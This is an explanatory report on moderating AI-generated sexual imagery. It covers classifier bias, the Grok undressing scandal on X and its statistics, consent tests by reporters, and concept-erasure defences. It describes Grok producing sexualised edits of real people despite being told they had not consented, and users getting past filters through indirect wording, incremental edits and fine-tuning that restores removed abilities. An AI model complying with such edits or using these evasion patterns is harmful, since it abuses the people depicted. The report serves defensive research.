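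To test the model, the team gathered 2,863 pictures, most of them AI-generated, and labelled them by hand in 15 categories, including sex organs, women's breasts and "sexy" pictures. SafeVision was right 91.3% of the time, well ahead of GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. It scored 92.0% on a larger collection labelled by AI models, where the team kept a picture only if four of the models agreed that it belonged in its category. This probably removed many of the borderline cases on which filters fail. Xu and colleagues also note that small vision-language models without special training often do worse than conventional classifiers, while large ones are slow and expensive to run on every image.

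The policy still has to include the right criteria. *What counts as harm* (2026), a feminist study of image-moderation tools, argues that by default they "normalise and eroticise pornography as legitimate entertainment". A policy that only separated pornography from other pictures would treat a professional performer's photograph and a fake nude of a schoolteacher alike. Even if the policy mentioned consent, the guard model's judgment of whether the person pictured had consented would be a guess.

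OpenAI now combines several kinds of filter. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's document on the safeguards of its image generator, says that classifiers assess the request before it reaches the image model. OpenAI calls this stage "upstream refusals", although the classifiers make the decision, not the image model. A safety model trained to reason about the company's content policies then checks the text and images that go into the generator and the picture that comes out. Because it checks both the uploaded photograph and the result, it has the information needed to detect that the generator has removed a woman's clothes.

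OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a system built on the same foundations, with added safeguards for risks that emerge as models become more capable. According to the card, OpenAI also uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful content in the training data. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card, for ChatGPT Images 2.6, that covers safeguards and ways to trace an image's origin.

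Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* reports that the company ran safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce what it should refuse. The card for a related model, *Gemini Omni Flash*, says that nobody should build the model into systems that engage in sexually explicit activities. This rule gives Google grounds to act against a customer, but it doesn't by itself block an image. Google has since updated its image models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Nano Banana 2.1, dated October 2026.

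CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* reports that outside testers obtained sexual images from leading systems in 2026, including ChatGPT's image generator, despite such safeguards.

### Scores for women and men

Leu and colleagues ran their three classifiers on photographs from two public collections. GCC came from an automatic search of the web, and MSCOCO shows everyday scenes. All the pictures were acceptable, so every flag was a false alarm. The table gives the share of pictures each classifier wrongly flagged, by the apparent gender of the people in them.

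| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier flagged nearly one in five web pictures of women, most of whom were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. It flagged few men, and many of those had features that people associate with women. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found a similar gap in paintings, where two of three classifiers wrongly flagged female figures more often than male ones.

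To find out what triggered CLIP-classifier, Leu and colleagues covered random parts of each picture and recorded how the score changed. The face mattered most. In one photograph of a woman beside a man who was wearing much less, the score depended mainly on her face. A plausible explanation is that the pornography in the training data showed mostly women, so the classifier learned to associate female faces with pornography. This is hard to check because little is known about how the classifier's makers chose the training pictures.

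CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged 8.4% of the GCC pictures of people with lighter skin and 1.9% of those of people with darker skin. The other two classifiers also wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often. But there were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people, and the comparison did not separate women from men, so a different mix of women and men in each group could explain part of the gap. CLIP-classifier also flagged younger people more often, at 12.3% of those who looked between 15 and 29, compared with 3.5% of those who looked between 30 and 64.

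Leu and colleagues did not measure how often detectors miss sexual images, partly because reliable collections of such images are scarce and partly because downloading them raises ethical concerns. Misses are the errors that matter most for abuse. If a detector gives women higher scores across all kinds of images, the same threshold may also catch a larger share of the abusive pictures of women than of men. If it responds less to darker skin, it may miss more fake nudes of Black women. Both are guesses, and testing them would require a collection of explicit pictures that researchers could lawfully hold.

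Newer models still judge pictures of men and women differently, though no longer always in the same direction. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared older classifiers with vision-language models on labelled pictures from GCC. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two others removed more pictures of women. Models that reasoned about their decisions were not consistently fairer, but their written explanations made the decisions easier to follow.

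Bias in a filter is also harder to measure with generated pictures, because the generator may depict women and men differently. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, used two versions of Stable Diffusion to produce 26,400 portraits from short descriptions such as an intelligent Asian woman or an unhappy White man. A standard detector flagged the women more often, but the generators had also shown more of the women's necks, shoulders and cleavage, whatever the description said. Doh and colleagues warn that the detector may be biased as well, so the higher rate could come from the detector, the images or both.

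A second measure helps to separate them. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied programs that rate the quality of generated pictures. One of these, PickScore, learned from people's choices between pictures. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which a generator starts, so that the finished picture would get a higher rating, and left the request unchanged. They then ran an NSFW classifier, and also calculated how much of the person was bare skin:

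skin exposure = body skin ÷ (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

With PickScore, the share of pictures that the classifier flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. A classifier reacting only to female faces could have produced the first result but not the second, so the pictures themselves had changed. Nobody had asked for less clothing, but the generator moved towards it because those pictures scored better on a measure of quality.

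### Abuse without nudity

Even a perfect nudity detector would be poor at detecting abuse. It would give a woman's own topless holiday picture a high score and a fake picture of her in a bikini a low one, although only the fake is abusive.

The bikini case is common. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarizes a WIRED investigation into people who used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put clothed women into bikinis, often without the women's consent. In a Reddit discussion, since deleted, one user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to remove her clothes. A bikini covers the body parts that most services block when bare. NudeNet also has labels for bare bellies and armpits, but a service that blocked those would block beach photographs too.

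Measuring what the edit changed would make more sense than scoring the finished picture, because it captures the harm much more directly. Suppose bare skin makes up 10% of a woman in an office photograph and 55% after editing. Any picture taken at a swimming pool could also show 55%, but the rise from 10% shows that the tool has undressed her. This check would also stop a swimwear company from editing its products onto a photograph of its own model, and it could miss a user who removes a little clothing in each of several requests.

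Even a filter that measured exposed skin would miss some of what women object to. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) reported on tests by the Guardian, which used simulated portraits rather than images of real women. Several chatbots removed religious head coverings but refused some requests to remove dresses. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab when asked, and that Google's Gemini removed it when asked to make the woman look more "western".

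A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had found something similar in March. In the letter *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (Dawn, 2026), the researcher describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with AI-generated hair. The other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes keeping a distorted or partial hijab.

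A nudity filter does nothing here because the finished picture shows a woman with her hair uncovered, as millions of acceptable pictures do, and NudeNet has no label for hair. But for a woman who never appears in public without a hijab, the picture may be as much of a violation as a picture in a bikini would be for someone else.

A guard model with a written policy could treat the removal of religious clothing as a kind of undressing if the policy includes that rule. A flat ban on such edits would also block some harmless requests, since a woman who wears a hijab may want to try out a haircut on a picture of herself.

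## Image editing of real people and the failure of Grok on X

When a program generates an image from a written description, the likeness of a real person has to come from its training data. A well-known actress may appear there thousands of times, but most women appear rarely or not at all, so typing their names produces a stranger's face. An editing tool doesn't have this limit because the user supplies the photograph. The tool keeps the face and changes the rest as requested, so it works as well on a schoolteacher as on an actress.

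Edit requests also give a text filter less information. A request for a picture of an actress contains her name, which the filter can check against a list, but a request to edit a photograph may contain only "her" and the name of a garment. A woman trying out a dress on her own picture could type much the same thing.

The best-documented failure of this kind involved xAI's chatbot Grok. Both xAI and X, the social network formerly called Twitter, belong to Elon Musk's group of companies. People can use Grok in private, through its own app and website or a chat window on X. They can also tag the @Grok account in a public thread, which replies there publicly.

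Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain how this arrangement changed the abuse. A man who wanted to share a fake nude of a woman used to have to find a tool, upload her photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X he could reply to her photograph and tag @Grok, which combined the request, the image and its publication in a single step. Any abusive image that the filters missed was therefore public immediately, whereas the user of a private tool still has to decide whether to share it.

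*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. Some of the worst examples involved teenage girls who had asked Grok for a harmless edit of their own picture, such as a portrait as a ballerina. Men then asked for sexual or degrading versions in the same thread, and Grok produced them.

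### From a new button to millions of images

The @Grok account could edit images before the scandal, from about April 2025, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In July xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which preserved people's faces better. On 23 and 24 December the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

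Many accounts date the launch to 29 December, when use of the feature took off. It is unclear how much the button itself contributed, because it sent users to Grok's website, where the result stayed private until they shared it, while most of the images that caused the outcry came from the public @Grok account. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) points to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. The @Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

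X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged roughly 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. X's safety team made its first official statement on 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the team blamed the people who typed the requests and did not apologise for the tool.

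On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image creation through @Grok to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that it had stopped @Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW reports that this restriction also applied to paying users.

### How many images there were

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled up the result:

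12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 65%

0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

That is about 190 images a minute for 11 days. With a sample this large, chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. These scale up to 23,338, and chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the estimate, and the centre was counting sexualised images, a category that includes children in swimwear.

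The centre's definition matters more than the sampling error. It counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, with sexual fluids, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The centre did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't separate edits of real women from pictures of invented ones, or tell whether the person had agreed or was already wearing a bikini. The Canadian commissioner repeats the total as three million sexualised "deepfakes", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

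Conger and colleagues used a narrower measure. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

In a separate analysis for AI Forensics, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and had a Google model describe them. Of these images, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41% despite different dates and software. The model recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary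 users or minor influencers.

Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a lower rate than the centre's estimate, which averages about 11,400 images an hour. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January. None of these counts shows how many women were abused, since one woman can appear in dozens of images. But even the lowest is very large compared with older collections. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

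### After the restrictions

AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Most of this drop came before X announced its new block on the 14th, probably because @Grok was already blocked. In the Canadian report, xAI dates the @Grok block to 8 January, the same day as the paywall, and says it extended the block to its other services on the 14th.

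Because the two measures started together, the figures can't show which of them worked. Users with verified accounts made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all afterwards. The paywall therefore excluded the people who had made about three-quarters of the images, but it could have lowered the share of revealing pictures only if those people asked for such pictures more often than subscribers did. The block is the more obvious cause. AI Forensics still criticised the company for charging for the ability instead of removing it.

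The block was also narrow. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website continued to make sexual images in private, and AI Forensics found far more explicit material there than on X, including full nudity and sex acts.

Filters usually have no information about consent, but Reuters reporters gave Grok this information. For *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), six male and three female reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked Grok for sexual or humiliating versions, and told it that the person had not agreed, was vulnerable or would find the picture degrading. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that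 Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the images would be used to degrade them.

In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). With so few requests, chance could account for the difference from the first round. Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it didn't reply, gave an error message or produced pictures of different people, so some of these may not have been refusals.

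ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time. This shows that a chatbot can refuse when the user says plainly that somebody has not consented. It is weaker evidence of how chatbots handle requests that don't mention consent, such as those people had used to get bikini edits from Google's and OpenAI's chatbots.

### The Delft study

Reuters tested how Grok responded to requests but did not examine what users were asking for. Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied how people used the @Grok account after the restrictions. X had refused their formal request for data, so they created ten accounts that opened the page of Grok's latest replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Each visit returned about twenty recent conversations.

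They collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the pictures were still available for 50,041. The team gave each of these conversations to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that handles text and images, with two questions. Had the user explicitly asked for synthetic NCII of a real person, and had Grok complied? The model answered yes to both for 2,643 conversations. One of the researchers then reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526 of them:

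1,526 ÷ 50,041 ≈ 3.05%

42% of the model's flags were false alarms, even though it had access to the conversation and the available pictures. People found the task hard too. When three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, they disagreed on questions that a guardrail has to settle before an image appears: whether some pictures showed a real person, whether the person was the same before and after the edit, and whether the result counted as intimate.

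The true share could be higher. In the 200-conversation test, Qwen3.5 missed less than 2% of the requests that most of the researchers considered abusive. But half of that sample came from conversations the model had flagged, which are rare in the full collection, so it may have missed a larger share there. If one in every hundred conversations it did not flag was abusive, there would be about 470 more abusive conversations, and the share would be 4%. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures could also raise the share, since users or moderators may have deleted the worst pictures. Even if all of those conversations were abusive, adding them to the confirmed cases would bring the share to just under 6%.

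Consent is uncertain here too. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these leaves 1,469 cases, or 2.94%. In those cases, the user wrote about the person as someone else, which makes consent unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

The 3% figure also doesn't show Grok's miss rate, the share of abusive requests it carried out, because the study covers only conversations in which Grok produced an image and so leaves out most of the requests it refused. For example, the miss rate would be 75% if Grok carried out 1,500 of 2,000 abusive requests, but 10% if it carried out 1,500 of 15,000. In both cases, those 1,500 could make up the same 3% of image conversations.

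The study's results are clearer on who made the requests. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone in the data who had asked for an image. Most of them appeared only once, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 857 cases (56.2%), and the nine most active for 309. Suspending each user after their first confirmed case would have prevented at most 687 cases (45%), because the other 839 were first cases. The sample included only some of the requests made on X, so some users who appeared once may have made many more. X was by then limiting the feature to subscribers, which should have made repeat offenders easier to identify.

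Most of the conversations (85.9%) targeted a single person. When each person is counted once per conversation, 80.9% of the targets were feminine-presenting and 19.1% were masculine-presenting. The two most frequent targets, both women in entertainment, appeared in 28 conversations each. The men included Musk and Donald Trump, who appeared in 20 conversations. Some of the pictures of these men may have been political mockery.

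Private individuals made up 22.7% of the entries, content creators 25.1% and celebrities 23.9%. These shares are much less reliable than the figures for gender, because the model assigned the right public role in only 52% of the entries that the researchers checked. Fontana and colleagues consider the figure for private individuals conservative, since the model may have put some of them in other categories. But it could also have mistaken little-known content creators for private individuals. It is safer to conclude that many targets were not famous than that "nearly one quarter" were private individuals.

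### Why 65% and 3% are not a before and after

Comparing the two best-known percentages does not establish that X had eliminated about 95% of the abuse by spring, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Source | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Photorealistic images of people in sexual situations or revealing clothes | 65% |
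| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for synthetic NCII of a real person and Grok complied | 3% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate judged only the image, while the Delft team also judged the user's request. If a user asked for an invented woman on a beach and Grok showed her in a bikini, the centre would count the image but the Delft team would not. Under the Delft definition, the share in early January would have been below 65%, but nobody can calculate how far below because the centre did not collect the requests.

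The samples also differ, because the centre drew from all the images Grok posted, while the Delft team could use only pictures that were still online when its model examined them. By February almost everyone who could ask @Grok for an image was a paying subscriber, so the two studies describe different groups of users. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and do not claim to know whether the abuse rose or fell.

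The two AI Forensics figures are a better guide to the change because both concern minimal attire. They suggest that revealing pictures on X fell sharply within two weeks, but they do not cover abuse in which the person stays dressed.

### Small edits that add up

Fontana and colleagues also sorted the 1,526 cases by what the user had asked Grok to change. A conversation could fall into several groups.

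| Requested change | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing or more bare skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Clothing removed or nudity increased | 42.2% |
| A particular costume | 28.4% |
| Props, visual effects or an added person | 25.5% |
| A different pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
| A different or more transparent material | 14.7% |
| A larger body part | 10.3% |
| A different cut of garment | 9.9% |
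| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| A different face or expression | 5.1% |

Photographers and clothing shops ask for many of these changes every day. A shorter hem, a wet street or a turn towards the camera isn't sexual in itself. But several such changes can turn a real woman's office portrait into an image that humiliates her, even if no single request would seem abusive to a moderator.

Suppose bare skin makes up 10% of a woman in the original photograph, and a filter blocks any edit that raises that share by more than 20 percentage points. A user makes five edits that each add eight points. The filter allows all of them, and the share reaches 50%. If the filter compared each result with the original photograph instead of the previous picture, it would block the third edit, which raises the share to 34%. This is difficult on X because another user can reply to an edited image and edit it further. The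 system would have to trace the picture back through the thread, which is one reason Fontana and colleagues want checks that cover the whole conversation.

The study gives stronger evidence that edits were combined than that they were made in sequence. Three-quarters of the cases fell into two or more groups, but a single request can fall into several. For example, a request for a skimpy costume is both a sexualised outfit and more revealing clothing. The researchers call the abuse incremental, and some of their examples are follow-up requests from users who wanted Grok to go further, but they do not report how many images went through several rounds.

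A measure of bare skin would miss some changes. Pose was the only type of request that didn't tend to occur with any other, so a user may ask Grok to put the woman in a sexual position without changing her clothes. In a typical costume request, the user attaches one picture of the woman and another of the outfit and asks Grok to combine them, so the text may contain nothing suspicious.

Swimwear is surprisingly rare in the table, given that "bikini" was among the most common words in the requests Bouchaud collected in December. Since the study includes only requests that succeeded, the simplest explanation is that the January block stopped most requests for bikinis but allowed other sexualised outfits. This is consistent with the leotards that Conger and colleagues found. Users may also have learned to ask for something else.

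### xAI's account and its reply to critics

In January, Musk defended Grok by saying that it acts only on users' requests. TechRadar's *It will refuse to produce anything illegal* also quotes him as saying that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that if "adversarial hacking" produces something unexpected, the company fixes the bug at once. X and xAI similarly told the Canadian commissioner that hostile users got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words, and that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate.

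This is partly true. People did use coded language, and those who asked for the images are plainly to blame. But AI Forensics found that in late December simple requests in plain words worked. The Canadian commissioner also rejected the idea that users' responsibility removes that of xAI and X, since the companies built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

A rule against illegal images would also fail to stop much of this abuse. The Reuters reporters avoided requests for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which American law on abusive images could cover. Grok's edits could humiliate the people in the reporters' photographs without clearly breaking such a rule.

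The companies said they had safeguards before the scandal. They listed filters on requests and outputs, including checks for words such as "child", and lists of hashes of known abuse images. Neither does much to stop users from making a new edited image of an adult whom the request calls "her". xAI had considered the risk that people would use its models for sexual exploitation, but rated even the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. It did not assess the privacy risks of @Grok separately, saying the account was only another way to reach existing services. This overlooked the main difference, that @Grok published its images.

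The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people told the newspaper that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports that European law required.

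When Reuters asked xAI about the results, the company repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies." X gave the Canadian commissioner a fuller answer, saying that it had started its crisis procedure on 28 December, searched for abusive posts, and suspended users who made repeated or serious violations. X said that by March these measures and the new restrictions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the original number. The commissioner objected that the main technical measures did not take effect for more than ten days. xAI had no reliable way to count abusive images from its separate app.

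xAI later told the commissioner that it had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, stopped free users from generating images in the Imagine section of its app, and begun testing a system that takes the context of a request into account. In June the commissioner acknowledged these steps but concluded that the companies had not demonstrated that they worked.

The same month, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on a new WIRED investigation. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), WIRED had found dozens of sexualised images and videos of women made with Grok Imagine. Some were photorealistic, and the women included celebrities and at least one politician. Users had described the scenes indirectly to get past the filters. Some of the material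 disappeared after WIRED asked about it. A few dozen examples can't show how common such images still were, and xAI has not published figures that would. Vergnolle reported that the European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December 2026.

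## Removing sexual content from models and protecting photographs from editing

Grok's filters had to block pictures that the model was able to make. Two other defences aim to make abusive pictures impossible to produce, so in principle nobody has to recognise an abusive request. Developers can remove the ability from the model, either by leaving certain pictures out of its training data or by altering the model after training. People can also make tiny changes to photographs of themselves before posting them, so that later attempts to edit them fail.

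### Filtering the training data

An image generator can draw only what it learned from its training pictures or can combine from them. This shows in how older models draw nude women and men. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, none of which refused any request. A commercial classifier judged 69% of the pictures unsafe when the request was for a nude woman, compared with 31% for a nude man. The models also drew men less accurately, sometimes with female anatomy. Schneider and Hagendorff say the likely reason is that the training data contained more nude women.

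Developers can try to prevent fake nudes by leaving nudity out of the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 did this, using a classifier to remove pictures that scored high for sexual content. Other researchers still got explicit pictures from the model, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

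Their own study concerns children. Because models can combine subjects they learned separately, child-safety groups recommend removing known abuse images and also removing every picture of a child from any collection that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations.

Creţu and colleagues first checked whether software could find every picture that showed a child. They compared more than 20 detectors, and the best one combined a model that analyzed both picture and caption with a long list of words for children. On a test set of about 10,000 pictures of people, it found 93.9% of those that showed a child. It also flagged 35% of those that didn't, and nearly two-thirds of the pictures it would have removed contained no child.

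Even a small miss rate leaves many pictures behind. The team estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in a collection of 2.3 million images after filtering, and about 519,000 in a second collection of 34 million, where the same detector found only 87% of the children.

The next step was to train image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of both collections. Testing them with abusive requests would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. This also combines a subject that the filter removes with one that stays in the data. They then estimated how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one such picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

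1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For example, a model that succeeds 23% of the time needs 12 attempts, as the filtered model trained on the smaller collection did. The one trained on the larger collection needed nine. When a program automatically improved the wording of the requests, the numbers fell to nine and seven, respectively.

Filtering made the children in the pictures look older, about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight in pictures from the unfiltered models. But needing a dozen attempts is unlikely to stop someone determined to get an abusive image. It could matter more on a commercial service that also monitors for repeated attempts, a combination the study didn't test.

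The filter also changed how the models drew subjects that often appear in pictures with children. The filtered models drew mothers who looked older, and those trained on the larger collection produced more painting-like pictures of women. The filtered model trained on that collection also had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had included children.

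Glasses are an imperfect substitute because they require a visible face and the children in these pictures were dressed. The study therefore can't show how easily a filtered model would produce actual abuse images. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger collections, where it would miss more pictures of children.

The same approach is harder to apply to adult women. An earlier team removed all pictures of people from its data and then couldn't get its model to draw people, so broad enough filtering can work. But hardly anyone wants a general image generator that can't draw women, so the developer has to remove only sexual pictures, which are harder to define than pictures of children.

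### Removing a concept from a trained model

Retraining a large generator is expensive, so most research in this area alters models that are already trained. In concept removal, developers change a model so that it no longer renders a particular concept, such as nudity, a gun or a painter's style.

These generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, and the words of the request guide each step. ESD, one of the best-known removal methods, turns this guidance against the concept. The original model predicts the noise twice, once with the word "nudity" and once with no words at all. The difference between the two predictions shows which way the word pulls the picture. The developers then train a copy of the model to pull the other way:

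target = prediction without the word − λ × (prediction with the word − prediction without the word)

The number λ sets how hard the copy pushes away from nudity.

Other methods change different parts of the model. AdvUnlearn retrains the part that interprets the request. UCE calculates new values for the connections between words and pictures, and Forget-Me-Not weakens the model's response to the chosen word. ConceptPrune switches off the units that contribute most to the concept. SafeGen trains the model on pairs of explicit and censored pictures. *VisualErase* trains it on nude pictures paired with clothed versions that keep the same person, pose and scene, so the model learns to add clothes instead of spoiling the picture.

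*AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's parameters alone and intervenes while the model generates the picture. It monitors a few attention heads, the units that control how the words and the parts of the picture influence one another. If the output of these heads resembles what they produce for a description of a nude person, AEGIS shifts that output in another direction.

The team compared its system with 16 others, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. It used 300 requests from a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet found in the results. The table covers some of the systems, and its second and third columns give the combined count of genitals and breasts for each sex. The last two columns give the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged, first for these requests and then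 for a separate set that sounded innocent but led to similar pictures.

| Removal method | Female parts detected | Male parts detected | Pictures flagged, public collection | Pictures flagged, innocent-sounding requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 20 | 45% | 98% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 149 | 19 | 47% | 83% |
| ESD | 86 | 10 | 39% | 80% |
| SafeGen | 49 | 0 | 16% | 24% |
| UCE | 40 | 3 | 18% | 30% |
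| ConceptPrune | 4 | 0 | 3% | 11% |
| AEGIS | 4 | 0 | 2% | 3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 2 | 3% | 17% |

The counts are of detections, and one picture can contain several. The percentages also include bare bellies, feet and armpits, which made up nearly half of all detections for the unaltered model, so they overstate how many pictures showed nudity.

Still, the differences between methods are large. Forget-Me-Not did no better on the public collection than the unmodified model, and ESD left about two-thirds of the female detections. Most methods also did worse on the innocent-sounding requests, probably because they weaken the link between particular words and nudity, and these requests don't contain those words.

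A single nudity score would hide differences between the sexes. With no removal, 87% of the detected genitals and breasts were female. UCE reduced the total but left a slightly higher female share, 93%. The male counts here are too small to prove much, but the gap is much larger in a separate test that used requests optimised by software to defeat safeguards. There, the unaltered model produced 484 female and 386 male detections. UCE left 293 female and 37 male, while another method, Receler, left 71 female and 213 male. A developer who compared only the totals could choose a method that works much better for men than for women.

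A low count of flagged pictures doesn't always mean that removal worked. When Huang and colleagues applied their intervention to randomly chosen attention heads, NudeNet flagged almost nothing, but only because the pictures were badly degraded. For this reason, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* also measures how often removal leaves no recognisable person. Some methods damage ordinary pictures too. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better, UCE raised the score from 69 to 110, while AEGIS left it at 69.

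Results on one model may not carry over to another. Stable Diffusion 2.1, with no concept removal, produced 73 female and seven male detections on the public collection, and NudeNet flagged 33% of its pictures. Filtered training data may explain part of the improvement over version 1.4, though the two models differ in other ways. AEGIS reduced the share of flagged pictures from 33% to 2%. On FLUX.1, a 2024 model with a different design, it reduced the share only from 37% to 13%, and from 85% to 40% on the innocent-sounding requests.

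Research has been slow to move to newer models. *VisualErase* and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* both came out in the autumn of 2026, but report their main nudity results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on the commercial generators of that time. Removing nudity from a model also wouldn't have stopped bikini edits like those on X.

### Why further training brings an ability back

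People who download an open-weight model often train it further, for example to add a drawing style or a new character. This can accidentally undo concept removal. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, removed guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods and then trained the altered models to draw a particular dog. The success rate of requests for guns rose from 2% to 24% with ESD and from 0% to 14% with Co-Erasing.

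Further training can bring back a removed concept because it changes some parts of a model heavily and leaves others much as they were. Li and colleagues found that certain attention heads keep producing nearly the same output throughout ordinary training. If concept removal has altered these heads, further training tends to move their output back towards that of the original model, and the concept can return with it.

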